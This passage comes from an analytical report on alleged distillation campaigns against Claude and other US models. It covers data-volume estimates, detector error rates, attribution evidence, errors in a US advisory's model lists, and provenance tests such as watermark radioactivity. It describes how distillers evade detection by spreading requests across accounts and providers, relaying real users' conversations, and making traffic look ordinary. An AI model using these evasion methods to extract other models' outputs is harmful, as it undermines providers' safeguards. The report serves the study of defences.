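Lambert took the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, their 16.4 million exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set used to fine-tune Olmo 3. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed length. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model's output averaged about 520 tokens per call, including its reasoning. At that length, the teacher would have written under 9 billion tokens, less than half of Olmo 3's set. Replies with full reasoning traces may be much longer, and a training set usually includes the prompts too, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

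In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fill about 150 such sets if each prompt took one exchange, but an agentic task takes many. At seven per task, the average for Lù and Reddy's successful attempts, the exchanges would cover about 22 million tasks. At 82, the average for a coding session, they would cover fewer than 2 million. The campaign was large on any of these assumptions, though perhaps only about twice the size of a typical set.

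Lambert also argues in that post that distillation is becoming less important, because developers now get more of a model's performance from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that people have oversold distillation's effect and that Chinese developers would keep progressing without it. It also calls distillation "relatively sample efficient" for giving a model its first reasoning skills, which fits Lambert's view that distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs a first set of good answers.

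Lambert wrote both posts before Anthropic published its September figures. Those figures cover five campaigns totaling about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, and DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million. Lambert described DeepSeek's use as a small experiment, which may have been right in February but doesn't fit the later figure. The argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the counts.

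### What a threshold would miss

No volume limit works well for identifying distillers, though one would be simple to apply. A limit of one million exchanges per organisation, for example, would miss Google's case, DeepSeek's February campaign and Xiaomi's campaign. A project the size of Lù and Reddy's could collect its training data dozens of times over before reaching that limit.

The same limit would include many customers who weren't distilling. The company with 1,000 heavy users of Claude would exceed it in less than three days. The Chinese app studio with the fake dating profiles would also exceed it, but more slowly, since its profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

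Moving the limit only changes which cases are misjudged. A limit of 100,000 exchanges would flag the 43 developers and still miss a project like Lù and Reddy's. A limit of 10 million would spare most ordinary customers but miss Zhipu's campaign and Moonshot's February one. A limit on each account would work less well, because Moonshot's relayed requests came to fewer than six per account per day. A limit of 500 a day would miss all of them and would probably flag Mason's heavy user on busy days.

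A limit on an organisation's total also requires the provider to know which accounts belong to that organisation, and a distiller can keep its count with each provider low by using several providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across providers and platforms. No limit would catch a developer that buys stored exchanges, as Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, did.

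Volume is more informative when compared with the customer's stated business. Three million requests a day may need no special explanation from a company with thousands of programmers, but a provider could reasonably ask a registered five-person design studio to explain the same traffic. High volume is a good reason to look at an account more closely. Once other evidence has shown that a customer was distilling, volume also helps measure how much the customer took. The two bills in Congress use volume in roughly the right way, as evidence of purpose.

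### Other measures

The share of a student's training data that came from the teacher describes the student and not just the traffic, but only the student's developer knows it, and it depends on which data one counts. Nine billion tokens from Claude would make up about 30% of a fine-tuning set that also contained 20 billion tokens from elsewhere, but a much smaller part of all the data used to train the model. The share can also be low when the teacher's contribution is large. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, and scores add almost no text to the final dataset. A high share doesn't indicate wrongdoing either, since Raoof and colleagues took all 100,000 of their examples from one teacher whose weights are public.

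Anthropic relies more on patterns than on totals. In February it said the hallmarks of a distillation attack are large volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. Its example was a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would be harmless alone but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

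Concentration on one capability is weak evidence of copying. MiniMax allegedly targeted coding and tool use, but a software company would use Claude for the same things. Among the 43 developers, the three most common tools in each coding agent accounted for more than 80% of all tool calls. Usage by a company that answers customers' questions about a single product would be even more concentrated.

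Repetition is also normal in software that calls a model automatically. A coding agent resends its instructions and the whole conversation with every call, and in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the provider had already stored 95.7% of the incoming text from earlier calls. Many variations on one task are more unusual. Raoof and colleagues rewrote 997 questions into more than 21,000 versions for their largest dataset. A provider would have more reason to notice those variations than an identical instruction at the top of every request.

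Both signs are least useful against a developer that sends its own customers' conversations to the teacher, as Anthropic says Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did. Real people wrote those requests for their own reasons, so the requests vary as much as ordinary use does. Xiaomi's requests included material from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages.

The content of some requests is better evidence of their purpose than any of these counts. Of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over ten days in June, 770,609 passed through a program that used Claude to clean up reasoning traces Zhipu had already collected from Claude. A company that only wanted Claude to write software would have little use for cleaned-up traces. Even a few such requests are strong evidence of training, but they don't show whether the customer had permission. An academic team might clean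 a few thousand traces in the same way for an experiment.

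## Detecting a campaign and naming who is behind it

Before a provider can accuse anyone of distillation, it has to distinguish the accounts involved from those of ordinary customers and then work out which organisation controls them. It does most of this with records that outsiders cannot see.

### Signals in requests and accounts

A single request is rarely enough to identify a distiller. The most suspicious requests ask a model to write out reasoning that its provider normally hides, and Anthropic said in February that it had built tools to detect them. Anthropic also described prompts in which DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Both kinds of request have innocent uses. A pupil may ask for the steps behind an answer, and a company testing its own customer-service chatbot may ask Claude to grade the replies.

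An account's overall activity gives the provider more evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare each customer's usage with their subscription, and to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use or handle as much traffic as a large company. New individual subscribers usually take a while to find uses for a model. A distiller has prompts ready on the first day, but so does a company that has just switched from another provider. These signals also miss a campaign that spreads its requests across many accounts, as Moonshot allegedly did with fewer than six relayed requests per account per day.

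Links between accounts are more useful, because unrelated customers seldom share a payment card or send nearly the same prompt at the same moment. In the February case against DeepSeek, Anthropic reported synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. It inferred that one operator was splitting its work across the accounts to get more done and avoid detection. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a security trade press report, says the joint advisory lists similar signs, including matching registration details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

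Links between accounts show that someone controls them together, but not why. In September Anthropic described an account whose operator had opened it with a randomly generated email address and used the same proxies as a banned group of accounts. The operator was a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. That raised a different safety concern, but Anthropic doesn't say that any customer was distilling.

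### How well automatic detection works

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that judges batches of requests. A small language model first turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares an incoming batch $Y$ with a batch $X$ of the provider's ordinary past traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

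$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

$k$ measures how similar two requests are, and each bar means an average over pairs. The first average is over pairs within $X$, the second is over pairs within $Y$, and the third is over pairs with one request from each. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the ordinary batch, 0.70 within the incoming batch and 0.62 between the two. The score is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.24 = 0.06. If the incoming batch were ordinary too, all three averages would be about 0.60 and the score would be close to zero.

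To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compared ordinary batches with each other and took the score that 95% of those comparisons stayed below. The provider therefore needs no examples of attacks. They tested the detector on 14 pairings of ordinary queries with queries from four published extraction methods, using batches of 1,500:

| Share of the batch that came from the attacker | Batches flagged |
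|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25%, 50% or 100% | 100% |

Detection drops at low shares because, under the formula, a batch with a fraction $\rho$ of its requests from the attacker has an expected score $\rho^2$ times that of a batch entirely from the attacker. At a 5% share, the expected score is 1/400 as large. Bigger batches help because they reduce random variation. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 1.2% of the batches with a 5% attacker share when each batch held 100 requests, and 74.4% when each held 1,500.

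Methods that score requests one at a time did much worse. One method scored a randomly chosen extraction query as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one 49.5% of the time, and another did so 70.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. PRADA, a 2019 detector of attacks on image classifiers, raised alarms on 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers when the researchers applied its original form to text. CAP, a 2026 method designed to alter a model's outputs as well as monitor traffic, caught 21.4% of attackers with 1.9% false alarms when used only for monitoring.

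The new detector is less reliable for providers that have hosted campaigns without noticing them, because it learns what ordinary traffic looks like from past traffic, which may include distillation. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of the reference data attack queries, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, and the detector caught almost none of the batches in which 5% of queries were attacks.

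These error rates are only a rough guide to the campaigns of 2026. The extraction queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia, while the alleged campaigns concentrated on coding and long, multi-step tasks. The ordinary queries came from public datasets, many of them built for a single task, and were probably easier to distinguish from an attack than a commercial provider's traffic would be. In one test, a deliberate attempt to look ordinary reduced detection at the 5% share from 84% to 70%, though it also reduced the student model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Anthropic says it has classifiers designed specifically to detect distillation, but gives no error rates for them in either of its accounts of the campaigns.

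### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when distillers are rare. In an invented example, a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillation campaigns. If the classifier catches 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it flags 900 campaign accounts and 4,995 others, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

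Now suppose the provider acts only if a flagged account also shares a payment method or login network with another flagged account. Say that 80% of the correctly flagged accounts have such a link, and 2% of the wrongly flagged ones do. That leaves 720 campaign accounts and about 100 others, so 88% of the remaining flags are correct. But the provider now misses 280 of the 1,000 campaign accounts instead of 100.

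| Rule | Campaign accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Classifier and link, if 2% of wrongly flagged accounts have one | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Classifier and link, if 20% of wrongly flagged accounts have one | 720 | 999 | 42% |

The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. The starting odds that an account belongs to the campaign are 1 to 999. The classifier flags campaign accounts 180 times as often as other accounts (90% against 0.5%), which raises the odds for a flagged account to about 0.18 to 1. The link is 40 times as common among correctly flagged accounts as among wrongly flagged ones (80% against 2%), so finding it raises the odds to about 7.2 to 1.

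The last row of the table may be more accurate for a provider with many resold accounts, because all of a reseller's customers appear to be linked. A link between accounts is strong evidence only if such links are rare among innocent customers.

False alarms also add up over repeated checks. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per batch and a provider checks 30 batches from each innocent customer, the detector will flag 8.6% of those customers at least once, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably trigger it repeatedly.

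SecureWorld points out that behavioural rules can mistake a benchmarking project or a large business customer for a distiller. A team that evaluates models sends thousands of similar questions in a burst and may ask for the reasoning behind each answer, much as a distiller would. A company that uses Claude to label data for a permitted sentiment classifier is even harder to distinguish from a distiller, because it really is training a model on the replies. Rules about linked accounts can also wrongly flag universities and offices where many people share one network, or a business whose stolen API key a distiller has used.

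Researchers and small companies face extra suspicion because of the types of account they use. Anthropic said in February that distillers most commonly exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up accounts, and that it had tightened verification for all three.

### What the provider can't see

A provider sees less when customers reach its model through another company. Anthropic says the February campaigns used third-party cloud platforms as well as its own API. A platform may hold the billing and registration details while the provider sees only part of the activity, so neither has everything needed to link the accounts. The advisory therefore calls on model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they know.

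Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests. Automatic filters can still examine a request as it arrives, but investigators can't later look for a pattern across months of traffic. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic learned more about the platform because its developers had used Claude to build it, through ordinary accounts whose records Anthropic kept. Anthropic banned those accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through the zero-retention service.

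That case didn't involve distillation, but a distiller could be equally hard to detect. Privacy is a legitimate reason to want zero data retention, especially for hospitals and law firms, so a provider can't treat the arrangement itself as suspicious.

One distiller's requests may be too small a share of a reseller's mixed traffic to detect, which is the problem Liu and colleagues measured. A developer that buys stored conversations sends the provider no requests to examine.

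### From a set of accounts to a company

Attribution is the finding that a particular organisation was behind a set of accounts. Anthropic says it attributed each of the three February campaigns to a company "with high confidence". It based these attributions on network addresses, request metadata, features of the infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic doesn't define "high confidence", but in American intelligence reports the phrase means the evidence is strong but the judgement could still be wrong.

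Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata. It matched the metadata in Moonshot's case to the public profiles of senior staff. It identified MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product roadmap.

The matches with staff are the strongest of these. A network address may lead only to a reseller's server that many customers share, but metadata that matches the profiles of several senior people at one company is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic hasn't said what the metadata contained or how many people it matched, so an outsider can't estimate the chance of a mistake. Someone could in principle forge metadata to frame a competitor, though Anthropic describes nothing that suggests this happened.

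Identifying an employee also doesn't prove that the employer ordered the work. Researchers sometimes buy their own access to a tool their company doesn't provide. That is a plausible explanation for a few hundred requests, but much less so for the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, because few employees would pay for that many themselves.

Timing is weaker evidence. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the first day, and at any given time several AI developers have a launch coming up. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could have recorded a prediction and tested it against the launch, but it described the match publicly only after the launch.

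In its September report, Anthropic explains less about how it attributed the campaigns, though it again claims high confidence. It may have been able to identify some senders from the content of their requests, such as those in which Alibaba allegedly worked on its internal systems. Where Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi shared accounts, Anthropic had to attribute each part of the traffic separately, and an error would assign one company's exchanges to another.

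Anthropic is more cautious about motives. It says that Xiaomi "may have" offered and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect developers' conversations and replay them through Claude. The evidence is that most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. But Xiaomi could have run the trial to attract customers and only later thought of using the conversations. The dates are much stronger evidence that the trial supplied the data than that Xiaomi offered it for that purpose.

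### What outsiders can check

For the network of fake dating apps in the same report, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and app package names, which other investigators can look up in their own records. It published no such identifiers for the distillation campaigns. It may have good reasons, since publishing them could show the distillers how they were found, and some of the accounts relied on credentials stolen from legitimate customers. But readers then have to trust Anthropic's account of evidence it holds about its own competitors.

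Other parts of the September report are easier to test. The dates of Xiaomi's free trial are public. The services that route developers' requests between models could check whether their customers' conversations went to Xiaomi at the time Anthropic says. If Anthropic named the shell company that it says MiniMax uses to resell access, company registers might show who owns it.

Outsiders could also have tested the allegation that Moonshot answered some customers with Claude. 林 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that anyone can run a model whose weights are public, but only the company's systems and records show what produced an answer in its online service. A tester could ask a downloaded copy of Kimi and the online service the same questions and compare the answers. Differences might only mean that Moonshot runs a newer version online, and the test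 could miss Claude's answers because Moonshot allegedly relayed only some requests.

The best check would be for an independent reviewer to examine the records in confidence. A second provider's records would also help. Anthropic says partners confirmed some of its February findings, but it doesn't name the partners or say which findings they confirmed.

### What the joint advisory alleges

The advisory of 8 September looks at first like independent confirmation from the US government. The NSA, CISA and FBI make specific allegations about each company:

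| Company | Period | Teacher models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 listed, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer-service dialogue, and image and character creation |
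| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 and its successors | Improving Step 4's coding and agentic skills |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies don't publish the evidence behind these entries in their attribution section. Part of the advisory repeats what companies had already said. According to SecureWorld, it mentions MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported in February, and refers to industry disclosures about large proxy networks. So where the agencies and Anthropic agree, they may be relying on the same records.

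The agencies' and Anthropic's accusations also differ. Only the agencies accuse StepFun, and only Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies repeat the July accusation that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) attributed that accusation to Michael Kratsios. But Anthropic, which owns Fable, doesn't include it in its September report. Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

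That is a surprising gap, because the Fable allegation was the main US charge against Kimi K3. It doesn't directly contradict the charge, since Anthropic presented selected cases and the government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. Still, anyone judging the charge has only the government's statement to rely on and can't cite Anthropic's September report as support.

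Two of the agencies' broader conclusions go further than the evidence they give. The first is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, which the agencies base on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Traffic can show how much data a company collected, but not how much of its model's ability came from that data. The second is that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a much weaker charge than directing them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory infers this awareness and presents no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything.

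The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 had stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many people quoted the number without that qualification, so the agencies are right that it understates what the model cost to develop. However, it is disputed whether the missing costs included distilled data.

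### The dates that don't fit

The allegation against DeepSeek has a more basic problem. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the 12 models didn't exist yet:

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
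| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | March–April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | No models with exactly these names |

The last two entries probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025, although the first of them could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. Either way, at least eight of the 12 models came out after the original R1. Four of them came out in July 2025 or later, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, which is too late to count as mid-2025.

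Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the full V3.2 in December. If "R1 and V3" means every version of both models, DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for the May update of R1, and every model on the list for the final V3.2. But that reading conflicts with the agencies' description of R1 as "released in early 2025", and the collection would have had to continue well into the autumn. Either the list of models or the end date must be wrong.

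The entry for MiniMax has a similar flaw. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released M2.1 in December, however, and the agencies may be using a model's name for its whole series in both cases. Moonshot's list also contains one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". Most likely, someone compiled the lists from several sources without checking them against release dates.

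Because of these mistakes, the advisory gives little support to the best-known accusation, that the January 2025 version of R1 got its reasoning ability from American models. The only teachers on the list that clearly came out before R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for reasoning. DeepSeek could still have distilled every model on the list for one version or another.

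### What the accused have said

The accused companies have said little about the specific evidence. The day after Anthropic's February accusation, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement countering it. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek had not replied to a question sent outside office hours, according to 林. This silence should not count as an admission, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say nothing whether or not it did what it is accused of.

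DeepSeek had answered part of an earlier accusation in a paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025. The company's researchers said they had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included synthetic data. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly. This denial is more specific than any from the Chinese government, but it covers only the early models and came before Anthropic's accusations.

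China's Ministry of Commerce has replied twice. Its July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), followed the US accusation about Kimi K3 and was translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The translators remark that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, but the second would be an odd defence for a company that had not distilled American models.

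The ministry also argued that Washington was ignoring how soon Chinese models had come out after American ones, presumably meaning that there was no time to distil the American models. A short gap limits how much can be distilled but doesn't rule distillation out, since DeepSeek allegedly collected 12 million exchanges in two weeks in July.

In its September reply to the advisory, the ministry also accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" about AI. Xinhua's report mentions no objection to the advisory's dates, although they would have been the easiest part to attack.

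## Testing a finished model for another model's outputs

A provider's account records are private, but anyone can question a released model or download and examine an open-weight one. Researchers have used this access to develop provenance tests, which are statistical tests of whether one model was trained on another's outputs or started from its weights. The simplest test is to ask a chatbot who made it, while the most reliable ones depend on a hidden mark that the provider put in its model's replies beforehand.

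### Asking a model who it is

When a chatbot gives a rival's name as its own, users sometimes take this as proof of distillation. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often chatbots do this. They used software to repeatedly reword 50 questions about identity and find versions that made a model slip. Their "strict" score was the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be someone else's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25 and R1 scored 0.29, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost no suspicious statements. Many of these slips depended on hints in the question. When the researchers excluded questions containing identity-related words, V3's score fell to 0.07 and R1's to 0.05.

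The researchers also tested base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, higher than DeepSeek-V3, but the assistant version scored only 0.082. The larger Qwen 2.5 model fell from 0.211 to zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues text much as it appears on the web, where chatbot conversations are common, and later training teaches the model its own name. If so, the score mostly measures how thoroughly the developer did that training. A distiller can easily pass the test by training the model to give its own name, and a developer who skips that training can fail without having distilled anything.

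### Similar answers and sentence patterns

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Distillation can make answers more similar, but two good models can also give similar answers because they both solve a problem in the obvious way. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus had identical scores, and the measure can't show whether either company had permission to distill GPT-4o.

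Similarity did worse in an experiment where the researchers knew which model was the teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of one of five open-weight teachers and then tried to identify the teacher. A classifier using only text similarity ranked the right pairing above a wrong one 49% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

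They had more success with a classifier trained to recognise each teacher by its common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. From the students' writing, the classifier named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of these figures differ slightly between the paper's text and its table, but all are well above chance.

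At 71% accuracy, the classifier identifies the wrong teacher in 29% of cases. It must also output one of the five teachers, even for a student that never had one. The result might help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't support an accusation.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses an easier problem, whether a developer built one model by fine-tuning another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the proposed test is to send both models random prompts and count how often their outputs match. Unrelated control models show how many matches to expect by coincidence. It would suit a case like Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Moonshot's published weights. A distilled student usually starts from different weights, so it resembles its teacher less.

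For distillation, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect $S$ with an earlier model $R$ from the same developer. They collect replies from several possible teachers and measure how predictable each model finds them:

$$f = \ell_R(y \mid x) - \ell_S(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a possible teacher's reply, and $\ell$ is the average over the reply's tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. A lower $\ell$ means that the model finds the text more predictable. Suppose the values for two possible teachers are:

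| Possible teacher | Earlier model | Suspect | Score $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

B's replies are more predictable than A's under the suspect model, but the same was true under the earlier model, perhaps because B writes in a plainer style. From the earlier model to the suspect, A's replies gained much more predictability than B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

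The researchers tested the method on 19 small models they had distilled themselves, and it identified the correct teacher from four candidates every time. In one experiment, the signal appeared after a student had trained on 32 examples. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1's outputs. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a stake in the subject, but the code is public.

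Identifying the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether there was one. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method correctly flagged none of the others if they had set its threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they set the threshold using different teachers, it flagged a wrong candidate for 5 of the 19 models. The method also depends on reasoning traces, and it never identified R1 when the researchers used only R1's final answers. Outsiders can't see the full traces of most leading American models, so they would struggle to test the most important accusations this way.

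Rawat and colleagues applied it to three real models anyway, and call the results preliminary:

- **Alibaba's QwQ-32B.** The likeliest teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. DeepSeek permits distillation, so this would probably be legitimate.
- **DeepSeek-R1.** OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also showed a preference for unusual typographic characters that is typical of o1. The researchers had to compare R1 with a much smaller DeepSeek model from a year earlier, so anything DeepSeek's models had absorbed since then, including from the web, could have affected the result.
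- **OpenAI's GPT-OSS.** The likeliest teachers were R1 and the QwQ preview. OpenAI has published no suitable earlier model, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and consider the result highly uncertain.

The R1 result is more relevant to the original accusation against DeepSeek than anything in the joint advisory, which doesn't list o1 among DeepSeek's teachers. But anyone who treats the R1 result as proof would also have to take seriously the weaker result suggesting that OpenAI distilled Chinese models.

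### Training models for comparison

An investigator can also train comparison models, known as shadow models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. They then measured how well each model, and each suspect, predicted the teacher's reasoning over 500 questions. If $M$ is the number of independent comparison models and $m$ is the number that score at least as high as the suspect, then the p-value is:

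$$p = \frac{1 + m}{M + 1}$$

The test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones. Single questions were nearly useless for telling the two groups apart because their scores overlapped heavily, but the small differences added up over the whole set of questions.

With 50 independent comparison models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. An investigator who tested 50 innocent companies at that level would expect to accuse one of them. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 comparison models, which would be very expensive at the size of a leading model.

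The test also assumes that the provider already knows which of its exchanges the suspect trained on, so it relies on the same attribution of accounts that it might be expected to confirm. A more basic problem is that the independent models learned only from reference answers. A model trained on a different AI model's reasoning might resemble the teacher more than they do, and Chen and Du didn't test that case. Their result shows that the test can distinguish training on the teacher's outputs from training on reference answers, but not that it can rule out training on another AI model's outputs, which is the most likely alternative.

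### How a watermark passes to a student

A provider can make detection easier by watermarking its model's text. Several words often fit equally well at a given point in a sentence, so the model can favour some of them without readers noticing. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary the model slightly favours. Anyone with the key can then detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a student model trained on such text picks up a faint version of the same preference.

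Suppose the key selects a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, so that a model with no contact with the watermark should choose selected tokens a share $\gamma = 0.25$ of the time. The investigator examines $N = 10{,}000$ tokens from the suspect and finds $k = 2{,}650$ selected ones, where chance would give about 2,500. The standard way to judge the difference is to divide it by the typical size of random variation:

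$$z = \frac{k - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}} = \frac{2650 - 2500}{\sqrt{10000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 3.5$$

An innocent model would produce an excess this large about 3 times in 10,000. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how much text the investigator examines, even when the share of selected tokens stays at 26.5%:

| Tokens examined | Selected tokens | z | Chance of this result from an innocent model |
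|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 265 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 2,650 | 3.5 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 26,500 | 11.0 | Less than 1 in 10²⁷ |

A z of 3.5 is good evidence that the provider's marked text reached the suspect's training data. It doesn't make the probability of guilt 99.97%, which also depends on the other evidence and on how many models the investigator tested. Among 1,000 innocent models, there is about a 23% chance that at least one would reach this score. The excess of 1.5 percentage points doesn't measure the teacher's share of the training data, and the result can't show who collected the text or whether they had permission.

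The calculation also assumes that each token is an independent piece of evidence. Investigators often prompt the suspect model with watermarked text, and *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model may copy phrases from its prompt. Sander and colleagues tested models that had never trained on watermarked text. When they counted repeated and copied phrases, the average p-value for text-only tests was below 10⁻³⁰, an extremely strong false positive. When they left those phrases out, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Anyone assessing a watermark result should therefore ask how the investigator handled repetition and copying.

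In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned an early Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers from another Llama model, varying the share that carried the watermark. How little of it they could detect depended on what they knew:

| Access to the suspect | Provider knows which replies the suspect's developer received | Provider doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
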